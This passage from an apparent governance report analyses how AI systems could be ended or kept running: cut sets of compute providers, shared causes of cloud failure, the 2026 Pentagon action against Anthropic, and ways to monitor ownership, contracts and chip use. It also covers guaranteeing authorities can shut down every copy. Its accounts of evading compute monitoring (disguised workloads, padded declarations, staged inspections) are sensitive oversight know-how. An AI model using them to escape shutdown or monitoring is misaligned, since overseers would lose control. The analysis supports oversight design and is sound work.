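| Both storage companies | 2 | Machines that restart have no weights to load |
| Ash and Birch | 2 | 25% of the compute is left |
| Ash and Cedar | 2 | 35% is left |
| Birch and Cedar | 2 | 40% is left |

Ash and the account-management service together are also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the service is a cut set by itself. The developer and the account-management company can each stop the system alone, but no provider can.

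Two of these rows depend on the time limit. The login service would not be a single point of termination if the developer could switch to another one within a day. Losing both stores would not stop machines that are already running, so that row belongs in the table only if most machines restart within a few days. If both stores were in Ash's data centres, losing Ash would eventually stop the machines at Birch and Cedar as well, so Ash would be a single point of termination even though it supplies only 40% of the compute.

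Adding compute providers does little to reduce the risk from the points above them. Suppose that in a given year each provider and each storage company has a 2% chance of withdrawing for good, and the developer and the account-management company each have a 1% chance. Suppose also that these events are independent and that nobody can replace what is lost that year. If one provider supplied all the compute, the chance of the system ending would be about 4.0%. With three providers, it would be about 2.1%. Even if the providers never withdrew, it would still be 2.0%, nearly all of it from the developer and the account-management company.

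For stoppability, the body has to repeat the exercise with the goal of ensuring that no copy runs anywhere without permission. Closing the login service no longer counts, because the developer's staff could keep running copies without it. Stopping two providers isn't enough, because the third could still run a copy. An order to the developer is enough if the developer obeys. If the developer refuses or has lost control, the authority has to reach all three providers, both storage companies and anyone else who has the weights. The system therefore has two single points of termination for continuity, but may have none that an authority can rely on in an emergency.

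### Five kinds of point

| Kind | In the invented system | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate decision | The developer withdraws the model | Its contracts, its board and its need for revenue |
| Legal order | A government orders the developer to stop | Courts, and the reach of that government's law |
| Shared software service | The login service | How fast the developer can switch to another |
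| Shared facility | One building that houses both stores | The distance between copies |
| Shared supplier | One company that maintains the chip software at two providers | Spare parts, and old versions that keep working |

Somebody has to make a corporate decision or issue a legal order, and whoever has that power can also threaten to use it. Software, buildings and supplies can fail without anyone intending it. The login service belongs in both groups, because it could crash or its owner could refuse to serve the developer. A spare copy of the software protects against a crash, but not against a refusal if the same company runs both copies. The body should therefore record separately who could stop each item and what could break it.

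### Common causes

A list of cut sets is only as good as the assumption that its members fail separately. Two providers may have the same owner, answer to the same government or use the same component. To find these links, the body can add a column for each possible common cause and look for repeated entries:

| Provider | Share | Controlled by | Country whose law binds it | Chip software maintained by |
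|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% | Holder 1 | X | Company M |
| Birch | 35% | Holder 2 | X | Company N |
| Cedar | 25% | Holder 1 | Y | Company N |

Holder 1 controls 65% of the compute, country X can give orders to 75%, and company N maintains the software on 60%. Each figure is above 50%, so the body has to consider three more single points that it could not see from the providers' names alone. Company N is the weakest case because the chips would keep working if it stopped its maintenance, but a faulty update could disable Birch and Cedar on the same day.

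A common cause of failure can matter more than all the independent causes, even when it makes up a small share of each provider's risk. Engineers often estimate the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that would also hit the others. In the earlier example, the chance of losing at least two of the three providers in a year was about 0.12%. If a tenth of each provider's 2% risk comes from a cause that takes out all three, that chance rises to about 0.30%, two thirds of it from the common cause. Nobody has good figures for beta among AI compute providers, so a body should treat any calculation that leaves it out as a lower bound on the risk.

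Simultaneous failures are weak evidence of a common cause. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Musk's xAI, all failed within about half an hour. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, all three were fully back less than five hours after ChatGPT's trouble began. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's failure on a routing error, while SpaceX blamed Grok's on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic leases Colossus 1, which is also in Memphis, so Claude and Grok may have lost the same machines. But no company published a detailed explanation, and the timing may have been a coincidence. The coding tool Cursor also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude, even though it uses models from several developers.

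### Counting the fewest parties

A body may want one number for how many parties it would take to stop a system. Blockchain researchers use such a count, the Nakamoto coefficient, which Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed in 2017. It is the smallest number of parties that together hold enough of some resource, usually more than half, to disrupt the network. Srinivasan and Lee calculated it separately for parts of each network, such as mining and software, and took the lowest result. Bitcoin's was one because, although it had many miners, most computers in its network ran the same program.

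For an AI system, the count is the number of parties in the smallest cut set. In the invented system, the count is two for the providers alone and one for the system as a whole. A developer that advertised a count of two would mislead people about its service, even though the figure is accurate for its providers.

The count is unreliable when the parties are not independent. Suppose ten providers each supply 10% of a system's compute, and the system halts if it loses more than half. Six must withdraw to halt it, so the count is six. But if seven of the ten must obey the same government, one order from that government can halt the system, and the count is really one. The body should therefore calculate the count three times: once for the companies, once after merging companies under the same control, and once after merging those under the same law. A large drop between two results shows whether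 the dependence comes from shared control or shared law.

Even a corrected count doesn't measure how likely the parties are to act. A system that only a court can stop has a count of one, and so does a system that any one of ten quarrelling suppliers can stop alone. The count is useful for spotting false claims of independence, but a body shouldn't use it to rank systems.

### Cloud failures from 2024 to 2026

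The clearest case of a hidden single point is from May 2024, when Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. By Google's account, its staff had left a setting blank when they created the private cloud a year earlier. The software treated the blank as a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year ended, without warning UniSuper. UniSuper kept duplicate systems in separate locations, but both belonged to the same private cloud, so the deletion removed both. It recovered using backups, including some at another company.

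The table compares this with some of the larger failures since. The 2024 and 2025 entries are based on the cloud companies' own reports. The 2026 entries come from Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*, which took its Azure figures from an outage tracker run by the firm Control Plane, not from Microsoft.

| Failure | Cause | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, May 2024 | Blank setting led to automatic deletion | About a week | One customer |
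| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Faulty data crashed the service that authorises requests | More than 7 hours | Worldwide |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Error in the system that directs traffic to a database | About 15 hours | One US region, with customers worldwide |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized configuration file | Nearly 6 hours | Worldwide, including ChatGPT and Claude |
| Microsoft Azure, February 2026 | Power or cooling failure | 20 hours 26 minutes | One US region |
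| Microsoft Azure, April 2026 | Software bug or automation failure | 11 hours 52 minutes | One US region |
| Microsoft Azure, May 2026 | Lightning disturbed the power supply to cooling systems | 22 hours 6 minutes | Part of one US region |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Server issues | More than 12 hours | Worldwide |

The power and cooling failures stayed within one region, while several of the software failures spread across the world. Distance between data centres protects against lightning but not against a faulty file that every data centre receives within seconds. The Google service that failed in June 2025 checked whether each request had permission, much as the login service does in the invented system. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, lost one of its storage services for more than two hours that day because part of it ran on Google Cloud, a dependency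 its customers could hardly have known about.

Such failures are common. Control Plane counted 18 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, an average of roughly one every ten weeks for each company. In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems, not to cyberattacks. He lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by Microsoft's November outage, but that outage mostly hit email, calendars and meetings, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude stopped.

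Only UniSuper's outage lasted longer than 72 hours. Under the continuity definition given earlier, none of the listed failures from 2025 or 2026 would have terminated an AI system, even one that ran entirely on the affected cloud. This is reassuring about accidents but is little evidence about deliberate withdrawal, because each provider was working as fast as it could to restore service, which a provider that meant to cut off a customer would not do.

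### The "supply chain risk" action against Anthropic

Providers that share no owner or component can still be subject to the same government. In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted a contract that let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces both statements.

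Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic's compute, and both are major military contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, concluded that Anthropic would lose the machines it needs to operate if the two companies obeyed the designation as Hegseth worded it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Microsoft and Nvidia, which had invested in Anthropic, also supply the military. Under that wording, a single official could have halted Claude through companies that compete with one another.

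The formal designations that followed on 3 March were much narrower. Hegseth made them under two statutes, and neither covered the sale of compute to Anthropic.

| Measure | What it covered | Would it cut off compute? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | Federal agencies' use of Claude | No | Court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Yes, if contractors obeyed | Unlawful |
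| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply to the military's national security systems | No | Set aside |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Use of Claude in the department's systems and contract work | No | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

The cloud companies did not treat the wider ban as binding. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had studied the designation and decided the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Google and Amazon also kept offering Claude outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. The California court described harm to Anthropic's sales. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the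 Food and Drug Administration.

In court, the government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. The California court ruled on 27 August that the ban was unlawful and that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The department could still choose another supplier.

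On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the surrounding words all describe hostile or deceptive acts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

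Hegseth's ban did not give him the power to terminate Claude under the test used for the June shutdown, because the law did not require the providers to obey and they didn't. But it came close. The California court noted that the department could have enforced the ban quietly by refusing to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. A provider that earned more from the military than from Anthropic might have given in. The body should therefore record how much each provider's business depends on the same government, even where that government has no legal power to give the order.

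The two routes also call for different protection. Hegseth's ban would not have reached a foreign provider with no US military business, but the June directive worked through Anthropic itself, so no choice of providers would have helped. The US government therefore remains a single point of termination for an American developer, no matter how widely the developer spreads its compute.

The department worried that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The California court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Anthropic is therefore a single point of termination for the public service but not for the department's copies. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, but the D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills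 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both positions make sense if the body considers the version now in use separately from the next one.

The ruling could also make AI systems harder to shut down. National Law Review warns that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can cut off a customer for not paying. A developer or provider that kept a shutdown power for safety reasons could also be designated if it sold to the US government, and it might give up that power to avoid the risk.

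### When to remove, guard or require a single point

To keep a system running, a body should remove a single point of termination if a substitute costs less than the loss it prevents. Suppose the login service has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost users $2 billion, an expected loss of $20 million a year. A second service that cuts the chance to 0.1% would save $18 million a year and is worth buying for less than that. The saving depends on the second service being independent of the first. If both are under the same account, owner or law, most of the risk may remain, as it did with UniSuper's duplicate systems.

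Some points can't reasonably be removed, including the developer and its government. The body should make these harder to misuse. A provider can hold deleted data for 30 days before erasing it and require two people to approve the deletion of a large account. A developer's board can require its own vote before anyone permanently withdraws a model.

Guarding against a government is harder because courts are slow compared with the 72-hour limit. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. That is fast for a case of this kind, but 17 days is more than five times the limit. If the providers had obeyed the government, suing afterwards would not have prevented a termination. A better guard is a law that suspends any shutdown order until a judge approves it, with a judge on call for emergencies. Only a legislature can pass such a law, so other bodies may have to settle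 for keeping enough capacity and a copy of the weights under another country's law, where export rules allow it.

A body that wants an AI system to be stoppable should require a single point from which it can be shut down and name who holds that point. That holder needs the legal power and the technical means to reach every copy, and should rehearse a shutdown. The shutdown order can still require approval from two of three named authorities, as suggested earlier, so the absence of one doesn't block it.

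A change that helps with one aim can undo the other. If a second company had the weights and the right to run the system, the developer could no longer end the service alone, but the authority would have to reach one more company in an emergency. Before approving a spare, the body should therefore redo both lists of cut sets and confirm that the authority can shut down the spare as well.

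## Monitoring ownership, contracts and capacity

The body has to watch who owns each provider, what the contracts allow and where the system runs, because a change in any of these makes the list of single points outdated. A provider's owners may stay the same for years, but Anthropic's contracts changed several times in 2026, and its workloads can move within a day.

If the body checks a source every *T* days, and the source lags behind events by *d* days, a change can go unnoticed for up to *T* + *d* days. Suppose the body checks an ownership register every 90 days and companies have 28 days to update their entries. A provider could then have a new owner for 118 days before the body found out, which is longer than the 90 days' notice in the SpaceX contracts. Daily checks would cut this to 29 days. Since a new owner can order a shutdown on its first day, the body should require providers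 to report a sale before it closes.

| Source | What it covers | Delay | When to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Listed companies, their large shareholders and some contracts | Days to months | At every filing | Companies leave out contracts they consider minor |
| Merger notices | Purchases above a certain size | None, but usually secret | At every sale of a provider | Licences, loans and hiring don't appear |
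| Ownership registers | Larger owners of private companies | Two to six weeks | Monthly | Small holders with vetoes may not appear |
| Reports by developers and providers | Whatever the body asks for | Set by the body | At every change, and yearly | Companies omit side letters |
| Customer checks | Who rents the machines | None at signing | At signing, and yearly | Customers use front companies |
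| Records of computing use | Chips, hours and rough type of work | Hours to a month | Monthly | Customers split or disguise their work |
| Audits | A sample of sites and documents | Weeks | Yearly, without warning | Companies stage the equipment |
| Rehearsals | Whether failover or shutdown works | None | Yearly, and after large changes | Staff prepare for the day |

### Public filings and merger notices

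Companies that sell shares to the public disclose a lot about their compute, but on their own timetable. The notice period in the Colossus lease became public two weeks after the announcement, and only because SpaceX was about to list its shares; a provider that stayed private could have kept it secret for years.

Filings are more reliable for identifying large shareholders. Under US rules that took effect in 2024, an investor whose stake in a listed company passes 5% of its voting shares generally has five business days to disclose it, although passive institutions get longer. A monitoring body could learn from these filings that an investor holds 7% of a listed provider, but perhaps not that the investor has the right to end the provider's contracts.

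Merger notices are unusual because companies must file them before a deal closes. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 deals notified to the US agencies in the year to September 2026. US law keeps the filings confidential, so a body outside those agencies would have to get copies from the companies.

For about a year, merger notices contained more of the information a monitoring body would want. Mondaq's *Old HSR Form Returns As Fifth Circuit Rejects FTC’s Bid* (2026) describes an expanded form that added roughly twenty categories of information, including details of investors and supply relationships, and raised the average filing time from 37 hours to 105. A federal court in Texas struck the form down on 12 February 2026. It found that the FTC had not shown that the benefits would "reasonably outweigh" the costs, and could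 not name one illegal merger that the old form had missed. On 19 March an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the FTC appealed. Companies may still use the longer form, but few have a reason to. Mondaq reports that the agencies invited comments until late May on which parts of it were worth having, and that the FTC may write a new rule.

The Texas court also observed that the FTC investigates only 8% of notified mergers, according to Mondaq's *Merger filing update*. At 68 extra hours per filing, that is 850 hours of paperwork for every merger investigated. If a body monitoring one AI system asked 20 providers about their investors and suppliers, and each spent 68 hours a year answering, the total would be 1,360 hours, less than one person's working year. The ruling is therefore weak evidence against asking them. It also concerned detecting illegal mergers, but a legal purchase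 can give one holder power over an AI system.

Companies may also file incomplete or altered documents. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's January 2025 lawsuit against the private equity firm KKR over at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. The department alleged that KKR altered documents for eight deals, omitted required documents for ten and failed to file for two. In August 2026 KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty of this kind. MLex's *KKR to pay record $250M fine to US DOJ* (2026) notes that KKR disputes the department's account and that the proposed settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. The lawsuit came more than three years after the earliest of these deals, so a body can't rely on penalties to correct a false notice in time.

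### Ownership registers

Registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, could supply missing ownership information about private providers, but they have become less useful in the US and harder to consult in the EU.

The UK register is the most open, and anyone can read its entries. Under the government's *Summary guidance for companies* (2025), a company must report anyone who has more than 25% of its shares or votes or can appoint or remove most of its board. In some cases it must also report people with significant influence by other means. Companies must update their entries within 14 days of confirming a change. But the register gives holdings only in bands, the lowest being from just over 25% to 50%. An owner who goes from 30% to 45% stays in the same band, though the increase may be enough to outvote the other shareholders. The rules also exclude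 companies listed on a main UK market, according to the *Statutory guidance on the meaning of significant influence or control over companies*.

The US has given up most of its register of company owners. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that American companies would never have to report their owners to FinCEN, and that FinCEN would delete the data it already held on US persons. Some foreign companies must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury wanted to relieve millions of small businesses, but the exemption also covers a private American data centre company that runs part of a major AI system. Unless that company sells securities to the public, a monitoring body may find no official record of who owns it.

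In the EU, common rules on beneficial ownership will apply from 10 July 2027. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that they will cover anyone with 25% or more of a company's shares, votes or other ownership interest. A person with exactly 25% will count in the EU but not under the UK's share test. Companies must also check separately for control by other means, even if they have already found a large shareholder. They have 28 days to report a change and must verify their information at least once a year. If a company can't identify any beneficial owner, the register lists its senior managers, and a careless reader could mistake them for owners. Companies listed on a regulated market are exempt.

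A monitoring body may have trouble getting access to the EU's beneficial ownership registers. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that had opened them to everyone, because it violated owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Applicants now have to show a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering or terrorist financing. Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* lists groups presumed to have this interest, including journalists, academics and prospective parties to a transaction. A developer about to sign with a provider might qualify, but a treaty organisation might be refused because its concern is compute rather than financial crime.

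Since 10 November 2026, registers have had 12 working days to answer a person's first request and seven working days to answer later ones. They can extend the first limit by another 12 working days. Even the seven-day wait, added to the 28 days for reporting a change, could leave the body more than five weeks behind. Many countries aren't ready to meet these deadlines. On 25 September the European Commission gave 18 member states two months to finish putting the access rules into law. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had put working access in place by the deadline, and found no new steps in eleven of the others.

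Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) argues for reopening the registers. In 2018 the organisation's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to link the Czech prime minister to a large agricultural company, which shows that outsiders can find things the authorities haven't looked for. But Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case* explains that on 3 September 2026 the CJEU ruled against a Latvian law that gave anyone access to information about every shareholder of a public limited company, including the small shareholders whom a 25% threshold misses. The judgment doesn't rule out restricted access, so a monitoring body could require each provider to give it a full list of shareholders in confidence.

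### Contracts that nobody publishes

Google and Anthropic signed the first version of their side letter in October 2022. The CMA first learned of the rights in it about 18 months later, on 18 April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. It had sent Anthropic an enquiry letter in that case on 8 April, so it may have found out simply by asking. Neither company had broken a duty to report the side letter, because British law generally lets companies decide whether to notify a merger. Google and Anthropic then signed a new version in August 2024, during the CMA's inquiry, so a body that asks only once may end up with an outdated contract.

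In its published decision, the CMA blacked out Google's percentage of Anthropic's equity, the size of Anthropic's spending commitment, the shares of Anthropic's compute that came from Google and Amazon in 2023, and two of the three rights listed from the side letter. The companies asked for these deletions to protect commercial secrets. Outsiders therefore can't tell how dependent Anthropic was when the CMA cleared the partnership, or measure how much that has changed. The CMA's procedure allows it to replace a figure with a range, such as "10–20%", which would have protected the exact figure and still given readers a baseline.

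A body can avoid the 18-month delay by requiring the developer and each provider to list all their agreements with each other, including amendments, side letters and spoken promises, within ten days of making them. The two companies should send their lists separately. If each forgets one item in ten, independently, both will miss the same item one time in a hundred. Separate lists don't help if the companies agree to hide an agreement, so the body also needs the right to search their files and a rule that neither company can enforce a term they have not disclosed.

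### What providers can record without reading customers' data

Cloud companies already keep much of the information a monitoring body needs, because they bill customers for usage. Heim and colleagues distinguish record keeping, where a provider stores information it already collects, from verification, where it checks what a customer has declared. From billing data and basic hardware measurements, a provider can work out how much compute a customer used and probably whether the customer was training a model or serving users. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't currently determine what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Telling one Claude model from another would presumably need such access too. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting customers by letting regulators request general usage figures while the details stay with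 the provider, unless an investigation or court case requires them.

A check on the customer's identity serves stoppability more than continuity, since it can reveal who else is running a copy of the system. It doesn't show who owns the provider, but the developer can run the same kind of check on the provider by searching corporate records for hidden owners. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates thorough customer checks as moderately effective, useful before a sale but unsuitable for ongoing monitoring. A developer that checks a provider only once could therefore miss a later change of ownership.

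*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several. Egan and Heim's scheme would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a limit, which requires no access to the customer's data. Suppose the limit is 10 million chip-hours a month, with the first warning at half of that. A customer that buys 4 million from each of three providers exceeds the limit by 2 million without triggering a warning. Somebody therefore has to combine the providers' records, which only works if they all identify customers and count hours in the same way.

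Providers also might not recognise the type of work if a customer tried to disguise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has systematically tested the classification methods against deliberate evasion, and that their accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers. Electricity use is an even cruder signal that can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, although infrared images can help locate an undeclared data centre.

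Compute accounting checks whether enough machine time is left over for undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes data centres that keep a registry of what their chips do, which a verifier checks. For example, 100,000 chips running for a 720-hour month provide 72 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 69 million, the remaining 3 million would be enough to run about 4,200 chips all month, or 4.2% of the total. If a dangerous system could run on 2%, that would be enough for two copies.

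A developer could also pad out the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the share of a chip's capacity in use ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the software. A developer could therefore declare a very inefficient task that seems to fill all the hours, do it more efficiently, and run something else in the time saved. To catch this, a verifier can repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the hours. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would issue receipts for each workload without revealing its contents. Such receipts could one day make the repetition unnecessary, but a body writing a rule in 2026 can't assume that its providers have the hardware.

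### Inspections and rehearsals

Records of chips are only useful if the chips exist. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits to data centres as highly effective but expensive and intrusive, and video inspections as easier to fake. Inspectors can be deceived even during a visit. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved filling a site with non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, while one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check identities in advance and test that the machines run.

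Inspectors don't need to test every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing or fake, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 5% are missing or fake, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% are, the same chance requires a sample of 299. This holds for a site of any size, as long as the inspectors choose the chips and can recognise a fake.

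Between visits, the body can check roughly where the chips are by timing their replies to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can delay replies from nearby chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using this method continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. It would help the body establish which country's law applies to the machines, but it can't show who controls them or what they are running.

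Only a rehearsal shows whether the system would keep running after losing a provider, or whether an authority could stop it. To test continuity, the developer cuts off one provider's machines and records how much of the job continues and how long recovery takes. To test whether the system can be stopped, the authority orders a shutdown, and every provider confirms from its own records that the chips are idle. This shutdown test covers only copies that somebody has declared.

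A company can inflate its results on either test by reserving spare machines for the day or keeping its best engineers on call. The body should choose the date and give only a few hours' warning, within limits that protect users. It should also forbid the developer to use the absent provider's login, storage or staff, since these would be unavailable if the provider had withdrawn permanently.

### Acting on an uncertain figure

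Suppose a body estimates a holder's share of the compute at between 46% and 54%, and the limit is 50%. The midpoint is exactly 50%, so a rule based on it would depend on whether the drafters wrote "more than 50%" or "at least 50%". More generally, when an estimate can be four points too high or too low, the choice of rule determines which mistakes are possible:

| The body acts when | Lowest true share it might act on | Highest true share it might overlook |
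|---|---|---|
| The midpoint is above 50% | Just over 46% | 54% |
| The upper bound is above 50% | Just over 42% | 50%, so it misses nobody over the limit |
| The lower bound is above 50% | Just over 50% | 58% |

Using the upper bound is right for a mild duty but harsh for a forced sale. If every value between 46% and 54% is equally likely, the holder has an even chance of being over the 50% limit. A body should then impose any duty for which a miss does more harm than a false trigger, such as registering the holding or giving long notice before withdrawing machines. If wrongly ordering a sale would do three times as much harm as a miss, the body would need to be at least 75% sure, so it should not order one.

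When someone has records that could settle the matter, requiring them to disclose those records is better than using either bound. Suppose a wrong decision costs $100 million either way. Deciding on the present estimate is no better than a coin toss, so its expected cost is $50 million. If workload records reduced the possible error from four points to one, the midpoint would be wrong only about one time in sixteen, and the expected cost would fall to $6.25 million. The records would therefore be worth up to about $44 million, and they should cost far less.

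The body's rules for handling uncertainty also affect how clear holders make their records. If the body acts only when the lower bound is above the limit, a holder just over the limit benefits from keeping its records vague. If it provisionally acts on the upper bound, the holder has a reason to produce clear records, since they could show that its share is lower. A sensible sequence is to apply the mild duties at once, ban further purchases and give the holder 30 days to produce its records. If it doesn't, the body can treat its share as 54%. This would be unfair where only the developer or a rival provider has the records, so the body should direct its demand, and any penalty for refusing, to whoever has them.

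To be cautious about stoppability, an authority should use the lower bound of its own estimated reach. If it must be able to reach 95% of the compute and estimates that it reaches 93–97%, it should assume 93% and look for the rest.

These rules don't help when the range comes from a disagreement about what to measure. The midpoint between 9% and 50% for SpaceX would be meaningless, because one figure is based on power and the other on spending. The body has to choose a measure before it estimates the error.

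### Who should do the monitoring

The developer has the most complete records but has a stake in the result. It may want to look independent before a share sale and dependent when it complains about a supplier. Each provider sees only its own part of the system, and giving Amazon or Google the combined records would show that company what its competitors supply. Comparing the developer's log of where it sent work with the providers' bills is a useful check. Both sides usually have an interest in getting the hours right, because the provider doesn't want to undercharge and the developer doesn't want to overpay.

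A government can demand documents that nobody else could get. But the US government is a single point of termination for American developers, so it would be judging its own power along with everyone else's. It may also lack the staff. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, has too little money and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would not fully close the gap. They propose using accredited private auditors, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

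Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine choose and pay them. The monitoring body should appoint the auditor, recover the cost through a levy on the providers, and replace the auditor every few years. The auditor should own no shares in the developer or any provider and sell them no other services. A company board or a trust can't compel anyone to admit an auditor, so it has to have a right of access written into the compute contracts before the developer signs them. A treaty organisation would need auditors from several countries, since few states would accept auditors who answered to a rival.

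An outside auditor also makes confidentiality easier. It can read the contracts and workload records, report the shares and the single points to the body, and publish only a range and whether the holder is over the limit. Prices can usually stay secret, because the tests use chip-hours, notice periods and veto rights. Security is a stronger reason for secrecy than commerce. A full list of a system's cut sets would show attackers what to target, so very few people should have the full list.

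Monthly records and yearly inspections are reasonable for a company that supplies 10% of the compute, but excessive for one that supplies 1%. The smaller company could instead confirm its owners and contracts once a year. The body should still inspect a few small providers at random, because otherwise a holder could quietly build up a large share by buying a dozen of them.

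## Writing rules that can be applied in a dispute

A holder accused of quietly buying up providers will look for gaps in the rule's wording. It might argue that an option isn't a shareholding, or that a system still doing 12% of its work hasn't ended. The body can settle many, but not all, of these arguments in advance by drafting carefully.

### Draft clauses

For continuity, the two central clauses might read:

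> *Acquisition.* A holder acquires the AI system's compute providers on the first day that the providers it controls, or can withdraw from the system, together supply more than the current limit. A holder controls a provider if it has any means of deciding whether the provider closes a data centre, stops supplying the AI system or replaces its senior managers, or of blocking the provider's budget, even if it has never used them. A holder's powers include those of everyone it controls or has agreed to act with, and any power it could obtain within 90 days without another person's consent.

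> *Single point of termination.* A party, facility, account or legal power is a single point of termination if its refusal, failure or use would by itself keep the AI system below 10% of its defined job for more than 72 hours in any 30 days. This must hold even if everyone else obeys the law, keeps their contracts and uses every substitute that worked in the latest rehearsal. An order counts if its recipients would probably obey it for that long, even if a court might later annul it.

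| Words | Argument they are meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| "on the first day" | The holder was over the limit for only a week |
| "can withdraw from the system" | A lender or landlord owns no shares, so the rule can't apply to it |
| "together supply" | A holder with 51% of a provider should answer for only 51% of its machines |
| "whether or not it has done so" | The owner has never interfered with the provider |
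| "by itself" | Someone who merely reported a fault to the government ended the system |
| "in any 30 days" | Each interruption lasted only 71 hours |
| "worked in the latest rehearsal" | An untested backup would have saved the service |
| "would probably obey" | An order of doubtful legality gives nobody any power |

A body that wants stoppability needs a different second clause:

> *Single point of termination.* An authority is a single point of termination if its order alone would, within one hour, stop every running copy of the AI system's weights and prevent anyone from starting another without the authority's permission, even if the developer refused to help.

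The last words exclude an authority that depends on the developer obeying it. In the acquisition clause, this body would count only a power to order a shutdown. It would drop the veto over the budget and the powers that a holder doesn't have yet.

### The date on which control passes

Suppose a holder already controls North, one of the four invented providers, with 35% of the compute. On 1 March it signs a contract to buy South, which has 20%. The sale closes on 1 June. The holder first orders South to cut off the AI system on 1 September, and the body learns of the purchase on 1 December. If the limit is 45%, the holder exceeds it on 1 June, because it can then give South orders.

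The duty to notify should start at signing, when there are still three months to stop the sale. If it started only when the power was first used, a holder that never had to carry out its threats would never have to notify. The date of discovery should affect only the body's own deadlines.

Control can pass before a sale closes, because buyers often make the seller promise not to take unusual steps before then without their consent. If that promise covers South's budget or its contract with the developer, the buyer has a veto from 1 March, which counts as control under the draft clause.

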